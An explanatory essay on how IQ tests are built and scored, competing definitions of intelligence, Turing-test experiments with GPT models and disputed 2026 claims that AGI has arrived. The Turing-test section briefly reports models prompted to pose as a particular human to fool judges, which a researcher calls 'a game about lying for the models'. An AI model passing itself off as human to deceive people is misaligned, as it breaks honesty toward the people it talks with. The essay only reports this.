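# Defining and measuring general intelligence, and what intelligence tests measure

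## How intelligence tests work

An intelligence test is a set of standard mental tasks, and psychologists treat the combined score as a measure of a person's intelligence. Schools use these tests to decide which children need special teaching, clinicians use them to diagnose intellectual disability, and researchers have used them for more than a century to study how people differ. Yet psychologists and philosophers still disagree about what "intelligence" means, what the tests measure, and whether anyone can compare very different minds, such as those of a child, a crow and a computer program, on one scale. All three disputes depend partly on how psychologists build the tests and score the answers.

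### Binet's scale and the first IQ

The English scientist Francis Galton made the first attempt to measure intelligence, in the late nineteenth century. According to Minton (1998), in *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level*, Galton assumed that people who could tell sensations apart very finely were highly intelligent. The French psychologist Alfred Binet thought this was the wrong way to measure intelligence. He had joined a committee that wanted to find the children in the Paris schools who needed special classes. As Akbay points out in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, Binet's official task was to diagnose these children, not to define intelligence or rank the population. This was difficult because doctors used their labels for mental disability so loosely that two of them could disagree about the same child.

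In 1905, Binet and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon published a series of 30 short tests in rising order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner moves a lighted match in front of the child and watches whether the eyes follow it. In another early test, the examiner offers a piece of chocolate and a white wooden cube of about the same size, to see whether the child can tell by sight which one is food. The harder tests mostly concern judgment, which *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) describes as the core of intelligence. A session lasted at most twenty minutes. It involved no reading or writing because Binet wanted to separate intelligence from schooling. He also wanted a method that did not rely on parents. He warned that a parent who hoped for a free place in an institution might even coach a child to appear disabled.

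Binet claimed less for his scale than many later testers claimed for theirs. He wrote that it gave "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", which he thought was good enough for practical purposes. Strictly speaking, he wrote, the scale did not measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid end to end like lengths. He also declined to predict how a child would develop.

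The 1905 scale had no age standards. Binet added them in 1908 and revised them in 1911. According to *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1916), by the American psychologist Lewis Terman, Binet tried the tasks on about 200 normal children between 3 and 15. If roughly two thirds to three quarters of the 7-year-olds passed a task, it became a 7-year task. Copying a diamond ended up at age 6, giving change at age 9, and naming sixty words in three minutes at age 12. A child's "mental age" was the age whose typical performance the child matched, so a 9-year-old who got only as far as normal 8-year-olds had a mental age of 8.

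But being a year behind means more at 4 than at 14, so the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age instead of subtracting one from the other. Mensa's *What is IQ* compares an 8-year-old who performs like a 6-year-old with a 6-year-old who performs like a 4-year-old. Both are two years behind, but the first child's quotient is 0.75 and the second's is 0.67. Stern wrote in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* that he wanted a number that would stay constant as a child grew up. Terman multiplied the quotient by 100 to get the familiar IQ, and published a much longer American version of the scale, the Stanford revision.

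To decide whether to keep a task, Terman sorted children of each age by their IQ on the scale and checked whether the high group passed the task more often than the low group. If not, he dropped it. This rule makes the parts of a test agree with one another, but it checks tasks against the same scale they belong to. Later critics have given the rule a lot of attention, and Akbay argues that this sort of circularity recurs throughout the field's history.

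The quotient doesn't work for adults, because performance on the tasks stops improving around the end of adolescence while age keeps increasing. An ordinary adult with a mental age of 16 would have an IQ of 50 at age 32. In 1939 another American psychologist, David Wechsler, solved this problem by comparing each adult with other adults of about the same age instead of dividing mental age by actual age. Test publishers have since adopted his approach for children as well. The score is still called an IQ, although it is no longer a quotient.

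### Inside a modern test

Wechsler's tests are still the standard. The current adult version is the WAIS-5 (Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, fifth edition), which Pearson published in 2024 for ages 16 to 90. An examiner gives it to one person at a time. To get a full-scale IQ, the person takes seven short tests, called subtests, which take 45 minutes according to Pearson's *Measure more with WAIS-5*. Further subtests complete the separate scores for five areas: verbal comprehension, visual spatial ability, fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed.

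Publishers keep the questions secret, since people who had seen them would have an advantage, but the types of task are public. In a matrix puzzle, the person might see a grid of nine cells with the last one empty. Each row contains a circle, a square and a triangle, and the number of dots inside the shapes goes up by one from left to right. The person picks the missing piece from a handful of options. In a vocabulary test, the examiner asks the person to define increasingly rare words. In a digit span task, the person hears a string such as 4, 9, 2, 7 and repeats it in the same order, backwards, or from smallest to largest. In a coding task, the person uses a key that pairs numbers with simple symbols to fill in as many symbols as possible before time runs out.

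The examiner now has raw scores, such as 16 puzzles solved or 62 symbols copied. To interpret them, the examiner needs to know how other people score. The test's publisher finds this out by giving the test to a large sample that resembles the population and recording the scores at each age, which psychologists call norming. Pearson's *WAIS-5 by the numbers* (2025) reports that the adult sample had 2,020 people, whom Pearson matched to the US census on five demographic variables.

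Collecting norms is slow and fussy work. Pearson is now about halfway through collecting data for the next children's edition, the WISC-6, and its *Field Research Examiner Hub* describes the process. Examiners must score 30 out of 30 on a training quiz before they test anyone. They get extra pay for recruiting children whose parents left school early, because such families are hard to find. Because of a passing joke, some children have been laughing whenever they hear the numbers 6 and 7 together, so examiners now read out a short prompt before the digit tasks that invites the child to get the laughing over with. Examiners have to give the test the same way in the norming study and in the clinic, because otherwise the comparison between the two is worthless.

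*Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) notes that Pearson excluded people with intellectual disabilities, psychiatric disorders and neurological conditions from the sample used to set the WAIS-5 norms. An IQ of 100 is therefore the average for adults without those conditions, which is probably a little above the average for all adults.

### From raw score to IQ

To convert a raw score, psychologists need the average for the person's age group and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around that average. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. The convention is to set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15:

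IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − age-group average) / standard deviation

Suppose people aged 30 to 34 average 40 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 8. Someone in that group who scores 48 is one standard deviation above the average and gets an IQ of 115, which is higher than about 84 percent of the group. A score of 56 becomes 130, higher than about 98 percent, and a score of 32 becomes 85. In an age group that averages 44 with the same standard deviation, a score of 48 gives an IQ of only about 108.

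Publishers usually do this with look-up tables instead of the formula, and they often adjust the scores to fit the bell curve more exactly. Even before this adjustment, scores at any given age are fairly close to a bell curve, according to *Of what value is intelligence?* (Gottfredson, 2008).

A real test adds a step because it combines several subtests. The table below comes from Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2024), a specimen report on a 70-year-old woman. Each raw score first becomes a "scaled score", on which the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 3.

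| Subtest | What the person does | Raw score | Scaled score against her own age group | Scaled score against ages 20–34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Explains how two words are alike | 31 | 14 | 13 |
| Vocabulary | Defines words | 40 | 15 | 16 |
| Block Design | Copies patterns with blocks | 31 | 11 | 8 |
| Matrix Reasoning | Completes matrix puzzles | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Figure Weights | Finds shapes that balance a scale | 15 | 10 | 8 |
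| Digit Sequencing | Repeats digits from smallest to largest | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Coding | Copies symbols from a key at speed | 62 | 11 | 9 |

When her answers are compared with those of her own age group, the seven scaled scores add up to 82. Pearson's tables convert this to an IQ of 111, higher than 77 percent of people her age. When the same answers are compared with those of people aged 20 to 34, the scores add up to 71, almost exactly the average of 70.

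### Why IQ is not an amount

IQ gives a person's position within a population, not an amount of intelligence in the way that kilograms give an amount of mass. The scale has no zero point representing an absence of intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice as much intelligence as someone with an IQ of 70. The steps on the scale are equal in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores vary, so the step from 100 to 115 does not necessarily involve the same gain in ability as the step from 130 to 145. Binet's remark about a hierarchy applies to the modern score as well as to his own.

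The average 87-year-old has an IQ of 100 because the norms for each age set the average at 100. When Winter and colleagues scored everyone in the WAIS-5 sample against the norms for ages 25 to 34, the average for people aged 85 to 90 was 77.8. A person whose IQ stays at 100 for sixty years has therefore matched the average of a group whose performance has declined substantially. New norms can also change a score without any change in the person. *To g or Not to g?* found that children's scores generally drop when a publisher replaces old norms with new ones.

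### Correlation and reliability

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, you can predict someone's position on one test exactly from their position on the other. At 0, knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Below 0, high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. Gottfredson cites a group of Scots born in 1921 whose IQs at age 11 correlated at about 0.7 with their IQs near age 80. Most of those who ranked high as children still ranked high in old age, but many people's ranks had changed.

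Correlation also explains why the woman in the specimen report has an IQ of 111, although her scaled scores average a bit less than 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, which would suggest about 109. Her IQ would be 109 if the seven subtests correlated perfectly, and about 123 if they did not correlate at all, because it would then be rare to score slightly above average on so many of them. The subtests correlate substantially but imperfectly, so her actual IQ lies between the two.

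Reliability is the consistency of scores across repeated measurements. One way to check it is to test people twice and correlate the results. For the WISC-6, Pearson has examiners retest some children 14 to 49 days later. Winter and colleagues give high reliabilities, between 0.90 and 0.97, for the WAIS-5's five area scores. If *r* is the reliability, the typical error in an IQ score is 15 × √(1 − *r*), so a reliability of 0.96 means a typical error of 3 points. Pearson lists that error for the specimen IQ of 111, along with a 95 percent confidence interval of 106 to 116. A difference of two or three points between two people therefore means very little.

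A consistent test can still measure the wrong thing. A bathroom scale that gives the same reading every morning is reliable, but it doesn't measure height. A test is valid if it measures what its makers intend, and validity is much harder to establish than reliability.

### Factors, fluid and crystallized ability, and the CHC model

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single common factor, which he named *g*, explains these correlations. Researchers still disagree about what explains the pattern.

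A factor is an unobserved variable that summarises a set of correlations, and factor analysis is the statistical method for extracting it. Suppose that scores on vocabulary, general knowledge and word comparisons correlate strongly with one another, as do scores on block patterns, jigsaws and mental rotation, while the correlations between the two sets are weaker. Factor analysis would reduce the six tests to two factors, which a psychologist might call verbal and spatial. Since the two factors also correlate, the psychologist can repeat the analysis on them to extract a more general factor.

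The best-known division of this kind is the psychologist Raymond Cattell's, between fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, such as matrix puzzles. Crystallized ability is the knowledge and skill a person has acquired, and testers often measure it with vocabulary. The two change very differently with age. Winter and colleagues found that people aged 75 to 79 averaged 101.4 in verbal comprehension but only 83.5 in fluid reasoning when scored on the norms for ages 25 to 34. Their study compared different age groups at one point in time, so some of the gap may reflect differences between generations, although adjusting for education barely changed it.

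John Carroll, an American psychologist, later reanalysed 461 sets of test data and arranged the results in three levels. Psychologists combined his scheme with the work of Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. The model has narrow skills at the bottom and broad abilities above them. Wilhelm and Schroeders's textbook chapter *Intelligence* lists eight broad abilities: fluid and crystallized ability, short-term memory, long-term memory and retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, processing speed, and reaction speed. *g* usually goes at the top, though Horn and some other theorists have argued against including it.

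The CHC model has shaped the tests themselves. The previous WAIS had a single score for what the WAIS-5 divides into visual spatial ability and fluid reasoning, and Pearson made the split to bring the test closer to CHC. But Wilhelm and Schroeders warn against treating the model as final, and the new norms give a small reason for caution, because the two new scores decline almost identically across adult life in Winter and colleagues' plots.

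## Why intelligence has no agreed definition

Psychologists built these tests without agreeing on what intelligence is. Binet thought it was mainly judgment. Wechsler saw it much more broadly, as a person's overall ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal with the environment. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists what they understood by intelligence, and fourteen replied. Terman said it was the ability to think abstractly. Colvin thought people were intelligent to the extent that they had learned, or could learn, to adjust to their environment. Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Haggerty listed mental processes from sensation to reasoning.

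The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with about two dozen experts and got about as many different answers. Both groups often mentioned adaptation and reasoning, but the later group said much more about metacognition (people's knowledge and control of their own thinking), which hardly anyone had mentioned in 1921. Some of the change probably reflects shifts in what people value. The psychologist Anna Ivanova points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* that knowing a lot of facts seemed like a hallmark of intelligence before people could look everything up.

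In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Most treat one of a few abilities as essential. Terman chose reasoning, the psychologist Walter Dearborn chose learning from experience, and Rudolf Pintner chose adapting to new situations. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. By a rough count, ten of the 18 definitions from AI researchers mention goals or ends, compared with about five of the 35 from psychologists. Prediction, a more recent candidate, hardly appears in the collection.

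Legg and Hutter think that many of these definitions express the same idea in different words. They say that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they had published a formula for this the year before. They argue that their definition already covers learning and understanding, since an agent needs both to succeed in many environments. Many of the definitions in the collection fit this account, but some conflict with each other. Arthur Jensen defined intelligence as a general factor in every kind of performance, while Anne Anastasi denied that it was a single ability. Someone who knows a great deal but learns slowly is fairly intelligent under V. A. C. Henmon's definition, which includes "knowledge possessed", but not under Woodrow's.

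### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar mess in 1950 with the word "probability". He thought it made little sense to ask whether a definition of a vague everyday word is correct, because the everyday word has no exact meaning for the definition to match. You can only ask whether the definition is a satisfactory replacement. Carnap called this kind of replacement explication, and he judged it by four criteria:

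- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although considerable differences are fine.
- **Exactness.** The new concept has explicit rules of use, which connect it to other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** Scientists can use it to state many general laws.
- **Simplicity.** This matters least, and mostly helps to choose between concepts that do equally well on the other three.

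Carnap's example was the concept of fish. People once used the word for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales. The new concept differs from the old one, but the change was worthwhile because zoologists can make many more general statements about the animals it covers.

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies these criteria to six definitions of intelligence, looking for one that works for both people and AI. Chen judges each definition in words, without a total score. The first, from the psychologist Edwin Boring, is that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure.

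| Intelligence is... | In its favour, according to Chen | Main problem, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Clear wording and a long record of useful findings about people | Leaves out infants, animals and anyone who can't take the test |
| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI developers already test their systems | "Complex" has no exact meaning that fits both people and machines |
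| Maximising reward | Very simple | Researchers can't compare a person's inner rewards with a program's |
| Adapting to environments | Simple and popular among experts | Too broad, since viruses and tardigrades adapt very well |
| Learning efficiently | Testable, and favours better design over more data | Children learn better than adults, so intelligence would fall with age |
| Predicting accurately | Simple and easy to test | Weather-forecasting systems would be intelligent |

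Defining intelligence as adaptation comes closest to a consensus, but still falls well short of one. In a 2018 survey that Chen cites, Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked AI experts about nine definitions. The most widely accepted was from the computer scientist Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, but only 56 percent agreed with it.

Chen could easily have reached the opposite verdict on some of these definitions. Chen marks down the definition of intelligence as adaptation because it would count tardigrades (tiny, very hardy animals) as intelligent, but Carnap accepted departures from ordinary usage when they helped science. Chen also objects that defining intelligence as efficient learning assumes unlimited data. This objection seems mistaken, because the best-known version of that definition, proposed by the AI researcher François Chollet,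 takes account of how much experience a system needs.

Chen favors defining intelligence as prediction but thinks the definition needs an addition. If two people both correctly foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, defining intelligence as prediction alone makes them equally intelligent, which Chen thinks is wrong. He therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He also separates spontaneous prediction, such as planning a trip, from reactive prediction, such as seeing that a car is about to hit you, and suggests that current AI may only be capable of the reactive kind.

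Adding "benefit" to the definition causes problems. Chen argues against the problem-solving definition by imagining a man inside an enormously strong and fast robot, who can solve many more problems but is no more intelligent. The robot also lets him benefit more from his predictions. If he and an ordinary person both foresee that a tree will fall on their house, only he can catch it. So benefit seems to depend partly on strength, and presumably on money too. It may also depend on preferences, since the person without an umbrella may not mind getting wet. The word is also hard to apply to a program that has no interests, which is much like Chen's complaint about reward.

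Another possibility, suggested by Carnap's work on probability, is that "intelligence" is one word for more than one concept. Carnap concluded that people used "probability" for both how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. Chen wants to avoid this result for intelligence, because "she is more intelligent than he is" and "this AI is more intelligent than that one" would then be about different things. But some hard cases make it look quite plausible.

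### Hard cases

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. A pocket calculator fits this definition because it is better at arithmetic than any person, but it can't learn or do anything else, and most people wouldn't call it intelligent. Requiring a wide range of abilities would exclude the calculator, but it doesn't specify how wide the range has to be.

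Whether natural selection is intelligent depends on the definition. It produced eyes, wings and brains, all of which solve problems that engineers find extremely difficult. It also fits the AI researcher Roger Schank's definition of intelligence as "getting better over time". But natural selection doesn't understand anything or look ahead, so it has no intelligence under definitions that require reasoning or prediction, though it is hard to exclude under definitions that consider only the quality of the solutions.

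Sternberg has defined intelligence as skill at achieving whatever you want in life. A woman who can master any subject in a few weeks might have no ambition and spend her life watching television. If she wants nothing else, she is a complete success by this definition, so achieving your own goals seems too easy a standard. If she wants to be a scientist but never gets around to it, she is a failure, although she is obviously brilliant. Defining intelligence as what she could achieve if she tried seems better, but a tester sees only what she does and has to guess how hard she is trying.

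The philosopher Ned Block described the best-known hard case in 1981. He was attacking the idea that intelligence is simply the ability to reply sensibly to anything anyone says. Imagine a typed conversation that lasts an hour. There is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is huge but finite. Programmers write down every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense, and store them all in a machine. When you type your first remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When you type again, it finds a conversation that begins with everything so far, and prints the line after that. Block's argument runs like this:

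1. If intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly to anything, then whatever has this ability is intelligent.
2. The machine has this ability.
3. The machine is not intelligent. It only looks up lines, and its programmers did all the thinking.
4. So intelligence is not just the ability to reply sensibly. It also matters how a system comes up with its replies.

The usual reply is that premise 2 is false because no such machine could exist. Suppose you type only 100 words, and at each word there are just ten plausible ways to continue. That gives 10<sup>100</sup> possible inputs, but the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so the table would be too large to store.

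Block answered that a definition has to capture what intelligence *is*, so it must give the right result in imaginary cases too. Changing the definition to "the ability to reply sensibly without needing an impossibly large memory" puts a condition on what happens inside the machine, which is what Block was arguing for. He seems to be right about this. Still, nothing in the real universe could keep up a long, unrestricted conversation by using a complete table, so such a conversation is evidence that something cleverer is going on, though it doesn't show how much cleverer.

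### Turing's test

Block was criticizing a later version of Alan Turing's test. In 1950 Turing, one of the founders of computer science, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, so he replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes. He didn't think a machine had to pass the test to count as thinking, since it might think very differently from a person.

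The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run several versions of the Turing test. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes the first, in which each judge talked to one partner online and decided whether it was human. Judges accepted the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 as human in 49.7 percent of games, and real people in 66 percent. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a more controlled experiment with five-minute conversations, in which judges accepted GPT-4 as human 54 percent of the time and real people 67 percent.

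In 2025, researchers at UC San Diego ran Turing's imitation game with three players, as he had described it. Judges talked to a person and a program at the same time and had to pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5 over the actual human 73 percent of the time, according to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the research for the university.

Programs can pass the Turing test, but it is less clear that the test measures intelligence. In the 2023 experiment, judges took ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for a human 22 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-3.5 (20 percent). They relied mostly on writing style and on social and emotional cues. In a later experiment, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person, but just over a third of the time without that instruction. Jones described the test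 to UC San Diego as "a game about lying for the models", which is probably a better description of what it measures than intelligence.

### Has AGI arrived?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with the breadth of human ability, also has no agreed definition. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without looking at psychologists' earlier work on it. Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it can act largely on its own and is better than people at most work that has economic value. *A Definition of AGI* instead uses the CHC model and requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A system could meet one standard but not the other, for instance if it matched an educated adult on mental tasks but couldn't do any job that requires hands.

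In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from an informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They judge this by breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by depth, meaning strong performance in each.

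As Johnson explains, they sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation and basic literacy; expert work, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They say that the best models have reached the first two, and point out that hardly any humans reach the third. They also reject several extra requirements. A general intelligence can make mistakes, because people do. It also doesn't need to move around, and they give the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech.

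The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects to the definition on three grounds. He says it is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". He also considers it too broad because it doesn't separate real intelligence from imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal doesn't separate gold from pyrite. His third objection is that it lists things intelligent beings can do instead of stating the essence of intelligence, which he takes to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

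The complaint about circularity is fair, and it also applies to many dictionary definitions. The comparison with gold is more doubtful. Chemists discovered that gold has a particular atomic structure, and they could use it to tell which yellow metals were gold. Feser assumes that intelligence has an essence of this kind. On Carnap's approach, it may not have one, and people have to decide which concept is most useful. Feser's definition also gives an observer no obvious way to tell whether a system is forming abstract concepts or only appears to be. He thinks we already know that computers only appear to be, because engineers design them to imitate.

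In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection. We don't fully understand how human minds work, but we know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to bring in intelligence. Like Block, Vannacci thinks it matters how a system produces its answers. But if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of cells and chemicals, it would seem to follow from Vannacci's version of the argument that humans weren't intelligent either. An explanation of how something works can also explain how it manages to be intelligent. To rule that out, you need a reason to think that the particular mechanism is the wrong kind. There is such a reason in the case of Block's machine, because the programmers had worked out every answer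 beforehand.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, objects to the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence, because such intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities. On this view, current AI has it in some senses and lacks it in others.

The dispute became much louder in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, but it had turned out to be "almost this blurry thing".

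Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He had made a similar announcement earlier that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw as evidence (TechSpot, 2026). The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports. Forrester, a consultancy, used its own definition and concluded that Astra met it.

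*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a paper by the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, found no generally accepted test for AGI. The society compared Astra with the tests proposed over the years. Astra had very high scores on some benchmarks, including 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It got 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it got either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on whether the software around the model kept its reasoning from one step to the next. For Turing's test, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

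More test results probably wouldn't have settled whether Astra is AGI, because people who know the technology well were applying different standards. Musser spoke to three of them for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because they could attempt almost anything people can put into words. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than current models need. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, says it lacks a creative spark.

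This vagueness causes practical problems. Huang could announce the same milestone twice on different grounds, and nobody could prove him wrong either time. For years, Microsoft's contractual rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so a disagreement about the definition could have become a dispute over a great deal of money. The label also doesn't help much in deciding what to do. On the day Huang celebrated, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

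### Does anyone need a definition?

Scientists often work without an agreed definition of what they study. Physicists measured temperature for about two centuries before they could explain what it was, and biologists still don't agree on a definition of life. Binet's scale was useful to schools although other psychologists rejected his account of intelligence. Researchers can also study an AI system without using the word "intelligence", by asking whether it can do a particular job, prove a theorem or help someone build a weapon. The answers matter whether or not the system is "really" intelligent. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because it is supposed to be general.

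On the other side, Joseph Chen argues that without a shared definition, everyone uses their own measurements and the public gets misleading comparisons, such as IQ scores for chatbots. Feser argues that you can't establish that a machine is intelligent until you have said what would make it intelligent.

Early physicists could do without a definition of temperature because their thermometers roughly agreed. Similarly, people who reason well also tend to learn quickly and know a lot, so Terman and Woodrow would have picked out many of the same children as intelligent, even though they defined the word differently. Reasoning, learning and knowledge are much less closely linked in machines, so whether a machine counts as intelligent depends on the definition. A calculator has one of these abilities without the rest, and a language model can know far more than any human while learning much less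 efficiently.

Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived needs to say what they mean by it, but others don't have to accept their definition. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have published ten tasks and said that an AI that completed eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence. People may disagree with their choice of tasks, and Forrester thinks several would require superintelligence, but anyone can check how many a system has completed.

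## What it takes for a test to measure something

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is perfectly reliable. If you weigh 70 kilos, it will read 73 every time. You can use it to tell whether you've lost two kilos since last month or are heavier than your brother, but not how much you weigh. Whether it is a valid measure of weight depends on what "valid" means, and psychologists have disagreed about this for a century. Saying that a valid test measures what its makers intend doesn't help much, because people also disagree about what it takes to measure something.

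### Whatever the tests test

In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked intelligence testing in a series for *The New Republic*. In one article, *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, he wrote that because the results are numbers, people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule. The two differ, he argued, because people have learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers, bricks or molecules.

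The following year, the same magazine published the most famous definition in the field, in Edwin Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, which he had written before Lippmann's series appeared. Testers had observed that people differ a lot in their scores, can't change them much by trying harder, and keep roughly the same rank when they take a different test. Boring thought that a rigorous discussion of these facts had to begin by saying that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this a narrow definition, wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence," and expected to extend the definition as more observations came in.

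Army psychologists alarmed many people by announcing that the average American had a mental age of about 14. To calm them, Boring replied that this was true only of whatever the tests tested, and that skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adult life. Some army surgeons had low scores but were competent at their work.

Under Boring's definition, a tester can claim that IQ tests measure intelligence, but only because the claim can't be false. If someone calls the number of seconds you can stand on one leg your "wisdom", that test measures wisdom in the same sense. Each test also defines its own kind of intelligence, so it makes no sense to ask which of two tests measures intelligence better. Boring departed from the definition by the end of his article, where he described intelligence as a common factor in many abilities and compared it to power in physics, which is a claim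 about something behind the scores. According to Akbay, this is what Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin had in mind when they said that testers wanted to have their cake and eat it too.

### Agreement with something outside the test

Another approach is to correlate the scores with something people already care about, which psychologists call a criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) point out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that an employer has no interest in whether workers can arrange blocks, but a block test might predict how well they do the job. With such a correlation, a tester can claim that children with higher IQs tend to get better grades, which may be all a school needs.

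However, predicting something isn't the same as measuring it. Parents' income also predicts grades, and nobody thinks it measures the child's intelligence. A direct measure of intelligence would be a better criterion, but if psychologists had one, they wouldn't need the test. Expert opinion is often no better than the test it is supposed to check. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as "rigid", partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter.

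*The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006) gives a more surprising example of the difference between prediction and measurement. Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that when groups differ in average ability, a test is generally biased if the same score predicts the same later performance in every group, even though many psychologists have considered such a test unbiased.

Suppose that one group averages 110 in ability and another averages 90, and that equally able members of the two groups have the same expected score, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Now take a person from each group who scores 120. Scores contain some luck, and high ability is rarer in the second group, so the second person is more likely to have been lucky. With a reliability of 0.9 in each group, the best estimates of their abilities are 119 and 117, so the first person will probably do slightly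 better later on. If people with equal scores do equally well regardless of their group, something is probably wrong with the scores.

### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl wanted to let psychologists talk about constructs, their term for attributes that no single criterion captures. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. If a psychologist says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead.

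The psychologist then needs more predictions. Anxious students should seem tense to the people they live with, and in the example their fraternity brothers' ratings correlate with the test at 0.45. They should also think less well when an experimenter gives them painful electric shocks, and this impairment correlates with the test at 0.55. If the test measured ambition, its scores should correlate with social class and career aims, but they don't. Cronbach and Meehl called a system of such laws a nomological network, and thought a construct gets its meaning from its place in one.

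Their example about intelligence shows how this works over time. A tester starts with seven tasks. Vocabulary, arithmetic and two others correlate, but reaction time and finding the middle of a line don't correlate with them, so the tester decides that intelligence is skill with words. This seems right at first, because low scorers also have trouble expressing their ideas and fall for bad arguments. But then the tester finds that a block-pattern task, with instructions given in mime, correlates strongly with the verbal ones, and has to reconsider.

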